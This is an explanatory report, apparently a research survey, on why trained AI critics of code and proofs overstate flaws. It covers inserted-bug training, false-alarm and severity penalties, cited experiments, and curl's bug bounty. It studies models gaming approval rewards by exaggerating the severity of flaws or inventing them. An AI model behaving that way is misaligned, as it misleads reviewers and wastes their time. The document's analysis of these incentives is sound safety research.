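| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The approval critic overstates more than the other two | Approval teaches exaggeration |
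| Both trained critics overstate more than the imitation critic | Any reward for finding flaws encourages it |
| All three overstate equally | The cause lies in the prompt, missing context or pretraining |
| The approval critic overstates least | Raters catch enough exaggeration to discourage it |

The same experiment could test the rival causes. Each critic would review the work with a neutral question and with one that presumes a fault, with and without access to the whole project, and with and without a length limit. Training on approval might increase exaggeration, compared with the other critics, only in some of these conditions, such as when the critic can't see how people use the code.

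If experts judged 20% of one critic's severity labels too high and 30% of another's, the test would need about 290 labels from each critic to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 20% and 25% would take about 1,100 from each. Training would be the larger expense, because two runs of the same procedure can produce noticeably different critics, so the researchers would need several runs of each version. They should also test each critic at several points in training, since light and heavy training may have opposite effects on exaggeration.

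Researchers could address part of the question now, at lower cost, by repeating Jin and Chen's test on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 and on the released versions of both models from before chat training. This would show whether the chat versions reject more correct programs. The pretrained versions would need worked examples in the prompt to follow the format, and chat training includes more than human ratings, so a difference wouldn't prove that training on approval caused it. But if the pretrained versions rejected correct code just as often, chat training would be an unlikely cause of the false rejections.

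## Does scoring critics on deliberately inserted bugs remove the incentive?

Scoring critics on inserted bugs removes part of the incentive to exaggerate. A rater who already knows about a bug can tell whether a critique found it, so the critic can't earn a high score from confident wording alone. But the rater still can't easily check the critic's other comments or the severity it claims for them. The method may also create a new reason to exaggerate, because a critic trained mostly on faulty work learns to predict faults.

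### How OpenAI inserted the bugs

For most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors followed this procedure:

1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT wrote and adds a subtle bug.
2. The contractor writes an explanation of the bug, as if reporting it in a code review.
3. The contractor runs an AI critic on the altered code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three tries.
4. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models, and the fourth, the "gold critique", is the contractor's own explanation from step 2.
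5. For each critique, the contractor answers the questions on the rating form, including whether it mentions each inserted bug (critique-bug inclusion), and gives an overall score.

The check in step 3 keeps the bugs from being too easy. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce it, but McAleese and colleagues say it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the researchers. They updated the critic used for the check twice during the project, and for much of the data, contractors had to fool an early version of CriticGPT.

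Inserting bugs makes obscure claims easier to judge, and the researchers had three other reasons for doing it. Raters who compare critiques of ordinary answers respond partly to style. They also struggle to notice when a critique has missed an important problem. Many ordinary answers contain no severe problem, so the critic learns less from critiquing them.

Contractors agreed much more often about which of two critiques was better when the code had an inserted bug and they could read its description.

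The critics that OpenAI trained without inserted bugs did worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that ratings were less consistent without inserted bugs, which led to a worse reward model. However, this result comes only from automated evaluations, with GPT-4 in place of human raters. Most of the data had inserted bugs, so leaving it out presumably also gave the critics far fewer training examples. The experiment is reasonable evidence that training on inserted bugs makes critics more capable, but it doesn't show whether it makes them exaggerate less.

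### The comments that the known bug doesn't cover

A critique that lists ten problems, one of them the inserted bug, gets the same full marks for critique-bug inclusion as a critique that reports only that bug. The other nine comments can affect the critic's reward only through the overall score, and to judge them for that score the contractor has to check them unaided. Contractors had a lot to check, since the model critiques averaged about 310 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the critiques contractors wrote of the same code averaged about 126.

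A developer couldn't simply count the other nine comments as false, because ChatGPT wrote the original code and it may contain natural bugs that nobody has recorded. A comment that identifies one of those bugs should be scored as correct.

Rewarding inclusion alone would be a mistake because it would encourage the critic to guess. If each comment had a 15% chance of finding the inserted bug, two comments would find it 28% of the time and ten would find it 80% of the time. OpenAI used inclusion as its main measure of progress for most of the project, but not as the training reward.

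An experiment on mathematics suggests that a critic can overreport flaws when its reward doesn't depend on whether each one is real. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a small model to solve problems and to mark each step of its own work as correct or incorrect. It marked 23.1% of steps as incorrect, while GPT-5-mini, which served as the judge, found 19.1% of them wrong. No person rated these critiques, and nobody inserted any errors, so the gap isn't evidence that human approval taught the model to overreport. The model earned its critique reward when its verdict on the final answer was right, whether or not its marks on the individual steps were accurate.

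So the experiment can't show what approval does. It is still informative because the reward checked only one verdict per solution, and a solution had about 250 steps. A version trained without the critique reward marked about 11% of steps as incorrect and caught 31.6% of the wrong ones. Adding the reward raised the share caught to 57.3% but also made false alarms more common. By the researchers' counts, about 57% of flagged steps were actually wrong without the reward, and about 49% with it.

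The real precision may be lower because GPT-5-mini is a strict judge. On one set of competition problems, it labeled 19.2% of steps wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, labeled 10.1% wrong. If Claude's labels are right, only about 27% of the steps that the trained model flagged on those problems contained an error.

The model objected less often to final answers, which the reward did check. It called 21% of them wrong on average, when 29% were. This fits the idea that a critic overreports mainly where nobody checks, but the evidence is weak because Xu and colleagues trained a single small model, and on the competition problems it overreported errors in final answers too.

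### Severity has to be on record

The person who inserts a bug is in a good position to judge its severity, since they know what they changed. Suppose a contractor alters a program so that it prints the wrong page number on the last page of a report. One critique says the final page number is off by one, and another says the bug corrupts the report and could cause data loss. Both mention the bug, so both get full marks for inclusion. If the contractor had recorded the bug as minor, the developer could give the second critique a lower score for overstating its severity.

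Recording severity would help only if the inserted bugs varied in severity. If 80% of them were serious, a critic that called every bug serious would match the recorded severity 80% of the time. Contractors would therefore have to insert minor bugs as well, even though the aim is to train the critic to find serious ones.

The record would also cover only the inserted bug. Even if the startswith() bug had been inserted and its severity recorded, the /safedir critique would have passed the check, because the exaggeration was in its other comments.

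### When almost every answer has a bug

Training on inserted bugs could itself teach a critic to exaggerate flaws, because most of CriticGPT's training items contained a bug, while much of the work that critics review in practice contains none or only small ones. This is an inference that nobody has tested on a critic that writes full critiques.

Suppose a critic notices a warning sign, such as an unusual loop condition, that is three times as likely in faulty code as in correct code. How likely a bug is depends on how common bugs were to begin with:

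$$\frac{P(\text{bug}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{no bug}\mid\text{sign})}=\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{bug})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{no bug})}\times\frac{P(\text{bug})}{P(\text{no bug})}$$

If 90% of the items are faulty, the odds are 3 × 9 = 27 to 1, or a 96% chance of a bug. If 20% are faulty, the odds are 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to 1, or 43%. A critic trained on the first mix would be right to write "this is a bug" during training. If it kept the habit on the second mix, it would sound nearly certain when a bug was less likely than not.

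The same arithmetic applies to severity, because the inserted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones. Suppose some feature of a flaw is twice as common among grave flaws as among minor ones. If 70% of the flaws in training are grave, a flaw with that feature has an 82% chance of being grave. If only 20% are grave in ordinary work, the chance is 33%. (All of these percentages are invented for illustration.)

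A critic can't infer where the bug is from a high base rate, though. A contractor who knows the bug is in line 12 can see that a confident comment about line 30 is about something else, and may mark it down. The high base rate would therefore probably affect how readily the critic comments and how sure it sounds more than its ability to find the bug.

CriticGPT hallucinated bugs less often than ChatGPT, but both sets of code in those comparisons had known bugs. A critic that expects to find a fault does the most damage when the code is correct, and McAleese and colleagues don't report how often CriticGPT objected to code confirmed to be correct.

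### Adding correct work

The obvious remedy is to include items known to have no flaws and penalize the critic for objecting to them. OpenAI included some unmodified answers in CriticGPT's training data, but nobody had established that they were free of bugs.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, come closest to testing what happens without controls. They trained small models to judge short Python functions. Some functions were correct, and the others were copies with a single change that made them fail a test. The model could call a function correct, or call it buggy and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program checked the counterexample by running both the function and the correct version on it.

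A valid counterexample earned the larger payment, an invalid one earned nothing, and the verdict "correct" earned a smaller payment whether or not it was true. A correct function has no valid counterexample, so claiming that it had a bug never earned a payment.

The table shows results for one of the models, a 3-billion-parameter coding model. The second column gives the reward for a valid counterexample as a multiple of the reward for "correct".

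| Functions in training | Payment for a valid counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy only | 1.7 times | Called 0% of correct functions correct by step 30, down from 80% before training |
| Half buggy, half correct | 1.3 times | Almost stopped reporting bugs |
| Half buggy, half correct | 2.7 times | Called 79% of correct functions correct at the end |
| Half buggy, half correct | 4.1 times | Called 45% of correct functions correct at the end |

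In the first row, the model learned to call every correct function buggy, even though it was never rewarded for doing so. Training on buggy functions made it more likely to call any code buggy, and there were no correct functions in training to counteract this.

The other rows show that controls help only if the rewards are balanced. When the reward for finding a bug was about four times the reward for saying "correct", the model reported bugs in more than half of the correct functions, although half of its training items were clean. When the reward for finding a bug was only 1.3 times as large, the model called nearly everything correct.

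Each row shows a single training run. A second small model gave similar results with controls, but Bottman and Oblomkov trained only one model on buggy functions alone. Their models gave a verdict and one input, whereas a critic writes several comments in ordinary language. The experiment also didn't involve severity. It does show that a model can learn to raise false alarms even if they are never rewarded, so checking that they go unrewarded isn't enough.

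Controls can also be part of the reward for each item. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes training a model to write a software test that exposes a reported problem. The model gets no reward unless the test fails on the original code and passes on a reference version. If the test does both, the reward increases with how well it separates correct repairs from incorrect ones. A test that rejected everything, like a critic that always objects, would get no reward because it would also fail on the reference version.

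A similar reward for critics would be based on the critic's reports on the same code with and without the inserted bug. The critic would earn full credit only if it reported the bug in the first version and not in the second. This would catch guesses, such as a warning about a loop that the critic would have given whether or not the loop was faulty. It wouldn't catch complaints about other parts of the code, because those parts are the same in both versions.

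### Bugs that look like real mistakes

Inserted bugs also differ in type from natural ones, and CriticGPT without search tended not to report types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. As a result, its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones.

A critic that learns which errors to leave out is doing the opposite of exaggerating, but it may also learn which errors to expect and report those too readily. If contractors often inserted off-by-one errors, for example, a comment claiming one would usually have been right in training. OpenAI hasn't published false alarm rates for each type of bug, which would show whether this happened.

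McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, hoping the bugs would look more like a model's usual mistakes. Others have since tried this and have mainly struggled to make the bugs subtle enough. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) reports that several models produced bugs that were too simple and easy to notice. Some of the bugs that GPT-4 inserted for an earlier benchmark came with code comments pointing them out. A critic trained on such examples could score well by looking for the comments. The paper's solution was to fine-tune a model on pairs of correct and faulty programs written by people.

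The researchers wanted bugs, so they also filtered out edits that only rearrange the code without changing what it does, such as turning a + b into b + a. These edits could make good bug-free controls because they show the same signs of tampering as an inserted bug. A critic that had learned to object to anything that looked altered would object to them too.

To check whether its data contained detectable signs of tampering, OpenAI trained classifiers to predict whether a person had altered a piece of code. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they weren't relying only on the cues the classifier had learned.

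Another approach is to collect accidental bugs. *BugPilot* (2025) compared bugs that AI coding agents introduced by accident during realistic development work with bugs they inserted on request. The accidental bugs had a more natural mix of types. Models trained on them to repair code did 2% better with half as many training examples. The study didn't train critics or compare the severity of the two kinds, but accidental bugs would probably include more minor ones.

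The drawback of accidental bugs is that they have no description or record of severity until someone investigates them, so they lack much of what made inserted bugs useful for scoring a critic. Even a realistic set of bugs may not be enough, since Trębacz and colleagues found that using OpenAI's code reviewer on real projects revealed problems that fixed benchmarks had missed.

### Marking every error

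If experts mark every error that matters in a piece of work, a developer can score the critic's other comments too. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematical proofs in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. They trained a verifier, a critic that reads a proof and lists its errors, on about 2,000 model-written proofs that experts had checked.

The experts marked the first fatal error, meaning one that breaks the whole argument, and any recoverable errors before it, meaning ones that a small correction would fix. A second language model, the meta-verifier, then compared each of the verifier's reports with the experts' notes and assigned a reward:

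| The verifier's report | Reward |
|---|---|
| Accepts a correct proof, or finds every relevant error and makes no significant false claims | 1 |
| Finds the fatal error but misses some smaller ones or adds a few false claims | 0.75 |
| Rejects a flawed proof for mostly wrong reasons, or makes many false claims | 0.5 |
| Accepts a flawed proof or rejects a correct one | 0 |

An extra false claim now lowers the critic's score, which critique-bug inclusion doesn't guarantee. But a verifier that rejects a flawed proof for an entirely invented reason still gets 0.5. If it finds nothing wrong with a proof that has probability *q* of being flawed, accepting the proof scores 1 − *q* on average, and inventing an error scores 0.5*q*. Inventing an error therefore gives a higher average score if *q* is above two-thirds.

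The mix of training proofs therefore matters even with this reward. Most of the proofs that experts checked were flawed because the researchers had chosen difficult cases. The researchers added about 1,200 correct proofs by having models repair flawed ones using the experts' suggestions, then having strong models check the repairs. If all 2,000 original proofs had been flawed, about 37% of the combined set would still have been correct, so *q* would be just under two-thirds for a verifier that knows only the mix.

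Kong and colleagues tested the verifier on 94 other proofs after each change to its training. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows before it, except that the fine-grained reward replaces the simpler one.

| Version of the verifier | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the right verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
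| Four-level reward | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-checked proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired, correct proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |

The extra flawed proofs made the verifier reject 43% of correct proofs, up from 34%. Adding correct proofs cut that to 19%, and the verifier still caught nearly as many flawed ones. This is the best evidence that clean controls work for a critic that writes explanations. With 94 test proofs, differences of a few points mean little, but the drop from 43% to 19% is large.

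The four-level reward, which penalizes false claims, barely changed how many correct proofs the verifier accepted. The mix of proofs had a much larger effect on that number. But the test scored only the final verdict, so it couldn't show whether the verifier made fewer false claims about flawed proofs.

Clean controls may also discourage critics from exaggerating how serious some flaws are. In a separate test of existing models, Kong and colleagues examined 95 correct proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected at its highest reasoning setting. It had been too strict on 94 of them, often because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a substantive error. A verifier that did this in training would earn nothing for that proof, which would discourage it from treating minor issues as serious errors.

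But this works only when the exaggeration changes the verdict on a correct proof. The reward doesn't check severity when a proof has real errors. For example, the benchmark includes a proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all closed curves enclosing a given area. The experts marked a sign-convention slip in step 5 as recoverable and the unproved assumption in step 9 that a shortest curve exists as fatal. A verifier that reported both would probably get full marks even if it described the slip as a disaster, because it is scored on whether it found the right error for the right reason and doesn't have to say which errors are fatal.

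A proof whose only faults are recoverable also counts as incorrect under these rules. A verifier that rejects such a proof over a slip in notation gets the same reward as one that points out the slip and says it is easy to fix.

The experts' notes contain what a developer would need to change this. The verifier could label each error as fatal or recoverable, and the reward could depend partly on whether its labels match the experts'. Kong and colleagues didn't try this. It would take little extra work as a first test of whether a critic can learn to report severity accurately, since the experts have already marked about 2,000 training proofs and the 888 proofs in the benchmark.

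## How large must the penalty for a false alarm be, and what does it cost?

The penalty for a false alarm must be large enough to make up for the false alarms raters miss. If they miss 30%, the penalty for each one they catch must be nearly twice the reward for reporting a real flaw. Otherwise the critic still gains from some reports that are more likely wrong than right. Larger penalties also discourage the critic from reporting real flaws it is unsure of. And unless the penalty takes severity into account, it does not discourage the critic from exaggerating how serious a real flaw is.

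### When reporting pays

Suppose a critic suspects a flaw and has a probability *p* of being right. Staying silent earns 0, and reporting a real flaw earns 1. A false alarm costs λ if the rater catches it, but with probability *f* it slips through and earns 1, like a real flaw. (This λ is unrelated to the highlight bonus in CriticGPT's search.) On average, a report earns

$$p + (1-p)\,[\,f - (1-f)\lambda\,]$$

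which is more than silence earns when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{(1-f)(1+\lambda)}$$

With λ = 1, the threshold is 50% if raters catch every false alarm, 29% if they miss 30% of them, and zero if they miss half. At that point a false alarm is as likely to earn a point as to lose one, so the critic loses nothing on average by inventing flaws.

If 30% of false alarms go undetected, restoring the 50% threshold takes a penalty of about 1.86. The table shows the penalty needed in other cases.

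| False alarms that slip through | To stop reports below 50% confidence | Below 80% | Below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 6.1 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 70% | 5.7 | 15.7 | 32.3 |

The rows from 30% to 70% match the rates at which people missed wrong answers and assertions in the experiments described earlier. Nobody has measured the equivalent rates for critiques.

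The right penalty can also change during training. In one of those experiments, raters missed more wrong programs as the model learned to win their approval. If a developer set λ at 1.86 and the share of missed false alarms then rose from 30% to 50%, the threshold would fall from 50% to 30%. The developer would have to keep measuring the share of false alarms that raters miss and raise the penalty when it rises.

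Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment on short Python functions offers a rough check on this arithmetic. Claiming a bug meant giving up the guaranteed reward for the verdict "correct", which works like a penalty. A program checked every claim, so no false claim was accepted. If a proven bug earns *R* times the reward for "correct", claiming one is worthwhile when the chance of proving it is above 1/*R*.

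That gives thresholds of 77%, 37% and 24% for the three reward settings tested on an even mix of buggy and correct functions. As the threshold fell, the model went from reporting almost no bugs to reporting bugs in more than half of the correct functions. One training run per setting is too few to confirm the exact thresholds, but the behaviour moved in the predicted direction.

### What a larger penalty silences

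Suppose a critic suspects 100 flaws. It has a 90% chance of being right about 20 of them, 60% about 30 and 20% about the other 50, so 46 are real. If it knows these chances and raters catch every false alarm, the penalty determines what it reports:

| Penalty | Threshold | Flaws reported | Real flaws among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 100 | 46 | 46% | 100% |
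| 1 | 50% | 50 | 36 | 72% | 78% |
| 4 | 80% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 39% |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

In an example with invented numbers, a critic with a penalty of 10 never raises a false alarm because it never reports anything. Meta's review tool came close to this because its filters hid almost all of the critic's comments.

The critic goes silent because silence scores 0 whether the answer is sound or has a fatal bug. A developer could also penalize it by *m* for each real flaw it misses, which lowers the threshold to λ/(1 + *m* + λ) when raters catch every false alarm. With a false-alarm penalty of 4 and a miss penalty of 3, the threshold falls from 80% to 50%. But the developer can only penalize misses of flaws it knows about, so inserted bugs are useful here too.

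Raters also make the opposite mistake and reject real flaws. If they do this with probability *g*, a critic that is certain of a flaw gets an average reward of (1 − *g*) − *g*λ for reporting it, which is positive only if *g* is below 1/(1 + λ). With a penalty of λ = 9, the critic gets more reward on average by leaving out any real flaw that raters would reject more than 10% of the time. These are likely to be the subtle flaws, which people most need a critic to point out.

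*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a method in which AI agents try to disprove each suspected security flaw before anyone reports it. The agents rejected about 135 of 171 candidates. They unanimously rejected a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, but it was later revived and became a published vulnerability. No reward was involved, but a strict filter has the same drawback as a heavy penalty, because people who see only what passes can't tell what is missing.

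### Making the penalty depend on severity

A flat penalty for false alarms doesn't deter a critic from exaggerating the severity of a real flaw, because reporting a real flaw isn't a false alarm. Penalizing false alarms more heavily when the critic claims a more serious flaw helps less than it might seem to.

On Saunders and colleagues' doubling scale, a minor flaw would be worth 1 and a critical one 8. Suppose the critic is 70% sure of a flaw that would be minor if real. Raters catch every invented flaw but believe the label on every real one. The critic's average reward is then:

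| Penalty for a caught false alarm | If it calls the flaw minor | If it calls the flaw critical |
|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever the label | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| Equal to the claimed severity | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The scaled penalty reduces the gain from exaggerating, but the critical label still earns eight times as much. The penalty for a false "critical" alarm would have to exceed 17 points to remove that advantage. If the critic were certain the flaw existed, no penalty would be large enough, because it would never apply. Even a steep penalty on false alarms alone ties the label to how sure the critic is that the flaw exists, not to how much harm the flaw does.

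The developer therefore has to penalize the exaggeration itself. Suppose raters catch an exaggerated label with probability *c*. The critic then gets credit for the true severity, minus *k* points for every point it overclaimed. If they don't catch it, the critic gets credit for the severity it claimed. Exaggerating stops paying when

$$k > \frac{1-c}{c}$$

If raters catch half of exaggerations, *k* must be above 1. If they catch 30%, it must be above 2.3, and if they catch 10%, above 9. These thresholds don't depend on the size of the exaggeration, so the same *k* works for slight and gross overstatement.

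A fixed penalty for exaggerating can discourage slight exaggeration but still reward gross exaggeration. With a penalty of 3 points and a 30% catch rate, a critic that calls a minor flaw medium loses 0.2 points on average compared with labeling it honestly, while one that calls it critical gains 4. To discourage calling it critical, raters would have to catch more than 70% of such cases. They may well catch gross exaggeration more often than slight exaggeration, but 70% is a lot to expect on an unfamiliar project.

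In practice the critic is usually unsure how severe a flaw is, and then *k* has to be larger. On a continuous severity scale, the best label for the critic has a probability of 1/(*c*(1 + *k*)) of being too high. With a 30% catch rate and *k* = 2.5, which is just enough to deter deliberate exaggeration, that probability is 95%. Lowering it to 50% takes a *k* of about 5.7. A penalty can also be too large. If raters caught every exaggeration and *k* were 9, the critic's best label would have only a 10% chance of being too high, so it would understate most flaws.

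No published reward for a critic appears to include a penalty like this, though companies may use one without describing it. *Sphinx* (2026) rewards a code reviewer for how much of a checklist its comments complete, and lowers the reward for overly long reviews. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) rewards comments for resembling human-written ones or for leading another model to the right fix. Kong and colleagues' reward for proof verifiers lowers the score for false claims but not for calling a small mistake fatal.

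The closest published example is a check made after the critic has finished. In Agarwal's method, agents also challenge the severity score of each surviving flaw, and they lowered it in 8 of 9 measured cases. The sample is small, and the agents were told to look for overclaiming.

### OpenAI's rule for when to comment

Trębacz and colleagues set their penalty by asking what a comment is worth to the person reading it. In their formula, *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*, *S* is the saving, *V* the cost of checking and *F* the damage from a false alarm. A comment is worth posting when

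$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose checking a reported flaw takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A flaw that would waste an hour later is worth reporting above 31% confidence. One that would waste 10 minutes is worth reporting only above 83%, and one that would waste 5 minutes or less is never worth reporting. Small flaws need stronger evidence because catching them saves the reader less time.

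The rule depends on an honest estimate of *S*, which overstating severity inflates. Reporting the 10-minute flaw at 50% confidence is worth 5 − 5 − 10 = −10 minutes, so the reviewer should stay silent. If the reviewer treats it as a one-hour flaw, the value becomes 30 − 5 − 10 = +15 minutes and the reviewer reports it. The reader loses 10 minutes on average each time this happens. The false-alarm term doesn't correct the mistake, because it applies only when the flaw isn't real.

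Trębacz and colleagues present the formula as a goal for the reviewer's comments and don't explain how they estimate *S* or whether the formula is part of the training reward. But severity labels do affect which comments the product shows, judging by OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. This page of user documentation suggests that people who want the reviewer to flag typos add an instruction such as "Treat typos in docs as P1", a high priority level. A critic rewarded for comments that people see and accept could therefore get more reward by labeling more of its comments as high priority.

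The damage from a false alarm should also depend on the label. A false warning about a typo wastes a minute or two, while a false "critical" warning might delay a release and take up several people's time. If *F* is 120 minutes for a critical claim, the one-hour flaw is worth reporting as critical only above 69% confidence, compared with 31% before. Setting *F* this way would require more evidence for alarming claims, but it still wouldn't penalize exaggerating a flaw that is certainly real.

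The rule also requires the reviewer to estimate *p* without regard to the costs. *When Policies Change Probabilities*, a blog post (Vaughan, 2026), summarizes a study that gave four AI reviewers the same evidence on 720 proposed code changes under two prompts. One prompt treated both kinds of error as equally costly, and the other said that accepting a bad change was ten times as costly as rejecting a good one. The second prompt should lower the threshold for rejection from 50% to about 9% without changing the estimated chance of failure, but Vaughan reports that the estimate changed. The study varied prompts, not training rewards, but it suggests that a penalty could also alter how sure a critic claims to be.

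### Why OpenAI treats training and deployment differently

OpenAI chose precision over recall for its deployed code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues argue that safeguards often fail because people stop using them, and that developers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer. They accepted what they call modestly reduced recall to keep developers' trust. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex writes by itself in the cloud.

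It is hard to know how many real flaws go unreported because of the penalty. OpenAI measured recall on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so flaws that nobody had noticed don't count as misses. On those known problems, giving the reviewer more computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. More computation may therefore improve precision without making the reviewer withhold as many findings as a larger penalty would.

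OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks that reward a model for writing good code, preferring to catch as many mistakes as possible. Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for these checks to be over-sensitive. The checks can use extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess what a developer intended, whereas a deployed reviewer works from ambiguous code and incomplete specifications and can easily mistake a deliberate choice for a flaw.

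Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that *V* is close to zero because nobody reads the alarms during training. If a false alarm wastes the equivalent of 2 minutes and a missed bug wastes an hour, an alarm is worthwhile above about 3% confidence that the bug is real.

False alarms in training can do harm, however. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) tested the effect of training a coding model with faulty automatic tests by adding problems whose tests the researchers couldn't verify, or whose official solution failed some of the tests. The model stopped improving before it got as good as it could have. The researchers suspect that it abandoned correct methods after the tests rejected them, and so couldn't use them on similar problems. Tests that let wrong programs pass were also harmful. So the damage from a false alarm can be much larger than 2 minutes if the same kind of alarm keeps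 recurring.

Trębacz and colleagues also warn against using one model to both write and review code. A code-writing model trained hard to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may learn overly cautious or stylized habits, which could make it a worse reviewer. OpenAI therefore trains code review as a separate task.

CriticGPT was built to help with training, but people read its critiques, so each false alarm took up a rater's time and could also lead to a wrong score in the training data. A critic used this way needs a false-alarm penalty closer to a deployed reviewer's than to an automated check's.

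### curl's bug bounty

The curl project's bug bounty shows what happens when reports pay well and reporters face almost no penalty for false alarms. The reports came from people, many of whom used AI to write them, so they aren't evidence of how a trained critic behaves. But the incentives were similar, and the maintainers recorded the burden the reports placed on them.

curl started paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real ones, according to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*. Stenberg is curl's lead developer. Only about 5% of the reports submitted that year had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% were what he calls AI slop. Each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours per report, or 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability.

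The maintainers couldn't just ignore unlikely reports, because curl runs on billions of devices. If checking takes 6 hours and a false alarm does no other damage, then by OpenAI's rule a report with a 5% chance of being right is worth checking when a correct report would save more than 120 hours. Catching a serious hole in curl could easily save far more than that.

curl's bounty paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports that Stenberg blamed this difference for the labels people chose: "that's why every report is labeled critical." Overstating a flaw carried little risk. HackerOne, which handled the reports, lowered the reputation of people whose reports curl rejected, but they could open a new account the next week. Stenberg described bans as similarly ineffective.

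Before AI, the effort of writing a convincing report helped deter false ones, as a penalty would. In May 2025, someone reported an exploit in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included a demonstration and debugger output. The debugger session was fake, and the function it named didn't exist in curl. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

Some people suggested charging a fee for each report and returning it if the report was sound, which would be a direct version of λ. To discourage anyone with less than a 5% chance of earning the bounty, the fee would have to be about $26 for a $500 bounty and about $526 for a $10,000 one. With a flat $26 fee, claiming a critical flaw would be worthwhile even with a 0.3% chance of earning $10,000, so the fee would need to grow with the claimed severity. Stenberg thought charging people was hostile for an open project, and neither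 curl nor HackerOne had a way to do it.

curl removed the reward instead and ended the bounty at the start of February 2026. Stenberg wrote that the aim was to remove the incentive for "made up lies". A notice in curl's source code explains that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith.

It is harder to say whether this worked. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially" by late February, but curl had also moved its reporting to another site, which may have put people off. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all involved AI.

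Removing the bounty can't account for the increase, and better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement in quality. Money wasn't the reporters' only motive. Stenberg thought many sincerely believed they were helping, and a developer at his talk said that reports to a project that had never paid a bounty had risen by 600%.

curl's current policy reduces the cost of checking instead of penalizing reporters. It asks people to submit low- and medium-severity problems in public, where anyone can help to fix them, and reserves private handling by the security team for high and critical ones. It also lists kinds of problems that curl doesn't consider vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks and most crashes caused by a malicious server. Reporters still choose the severity when they first submit a problem, so an exaggerated label can still send a minor bug to the few people with the least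 time to spare.

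## Who decides that an alarm was false?

A penalty for false alarms applies only when someone or something recognizes the alarm as false. At curl, the maintainers did this themselves and spent hours on each report. A critic in training makes many thousands of claims, so its developer needs a quicker check. The developer can ask the raters who scored the critiques, pay independent experts, train a second model, or run a test. A test is the best way to find out whether a bug exists, but it reveals little about how serious the bug is. A second model trained on expert judgments can judge claims that no test can check, and it appears to reduce invented flaws. However, the evidence for this comes mostly from mathematics, and the best-documented case used that same model to measure the improvement.

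### Raters and users

Asking the same raters to decide which alarms were false is the cheapest option but also the weakest, because the critic isn't penalized for the false claims that fooled them. A larger penalty makes up for this only on average, so the critic still earns a reward for the most convincing flaws it invents.

Companies that have released a critic can also use their customers as checkers, since people accept or dismiss its comments as they work. *ConceptRM* describes a filter, trained on such decisions, that reads a code change and a review comment and decides whether to show the comment. The training data came from a large internet company's code review system, where users had accepted about 25,000 comments, rejected 25,000 and ignored 25,000. The table shows how three filters did on 1,000 comments about open-source projects, half of which senior engineers had judged good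 and half poor.

| Filter | Poor comments hidden | Good comments hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on users' decisions as they stood | 78.0% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a prompt and no training | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| Trained on relabelled decisions | 48.6% | 13.8% |

The filter trained on the original decisions hid one good comment for every two poor ones, partly because people dismiss comments for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a deadline.

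To clean the labels, the researchers trained six models on different mixtures of the data. They used 100 expert-labelled comments to find the combination of models that hid the most poor comments for each good one lost, then relabelled everything with that combination. The strict version, which counted a comment as poor only if all the chosen models agreed, relabelled 70% of the rejected comments as good. The researchers deliberately chose a method that keeps doubtful comments, so this figure doesn't estimate how often users were wrong. But even a majority vote relabelled 56% of the rejected comments as good. A developer who treated every dismissal as a false alarm would probably penalize the critic for many sound comments.

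Accepted comments are the bigger worry for exaggeration. They can include overstated ones, because the strict relabelling changed only 4% of them. The labels also record only whether a comment was worth showing, so a filter trained on them can't learn that a comment was right about the bug but wrong about its severity. The researchers suggest that their method could supply reward models for reinforcement learning. If a developer used it to train a critic that way, acceptances would again serve as an approval reward.

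### Experts

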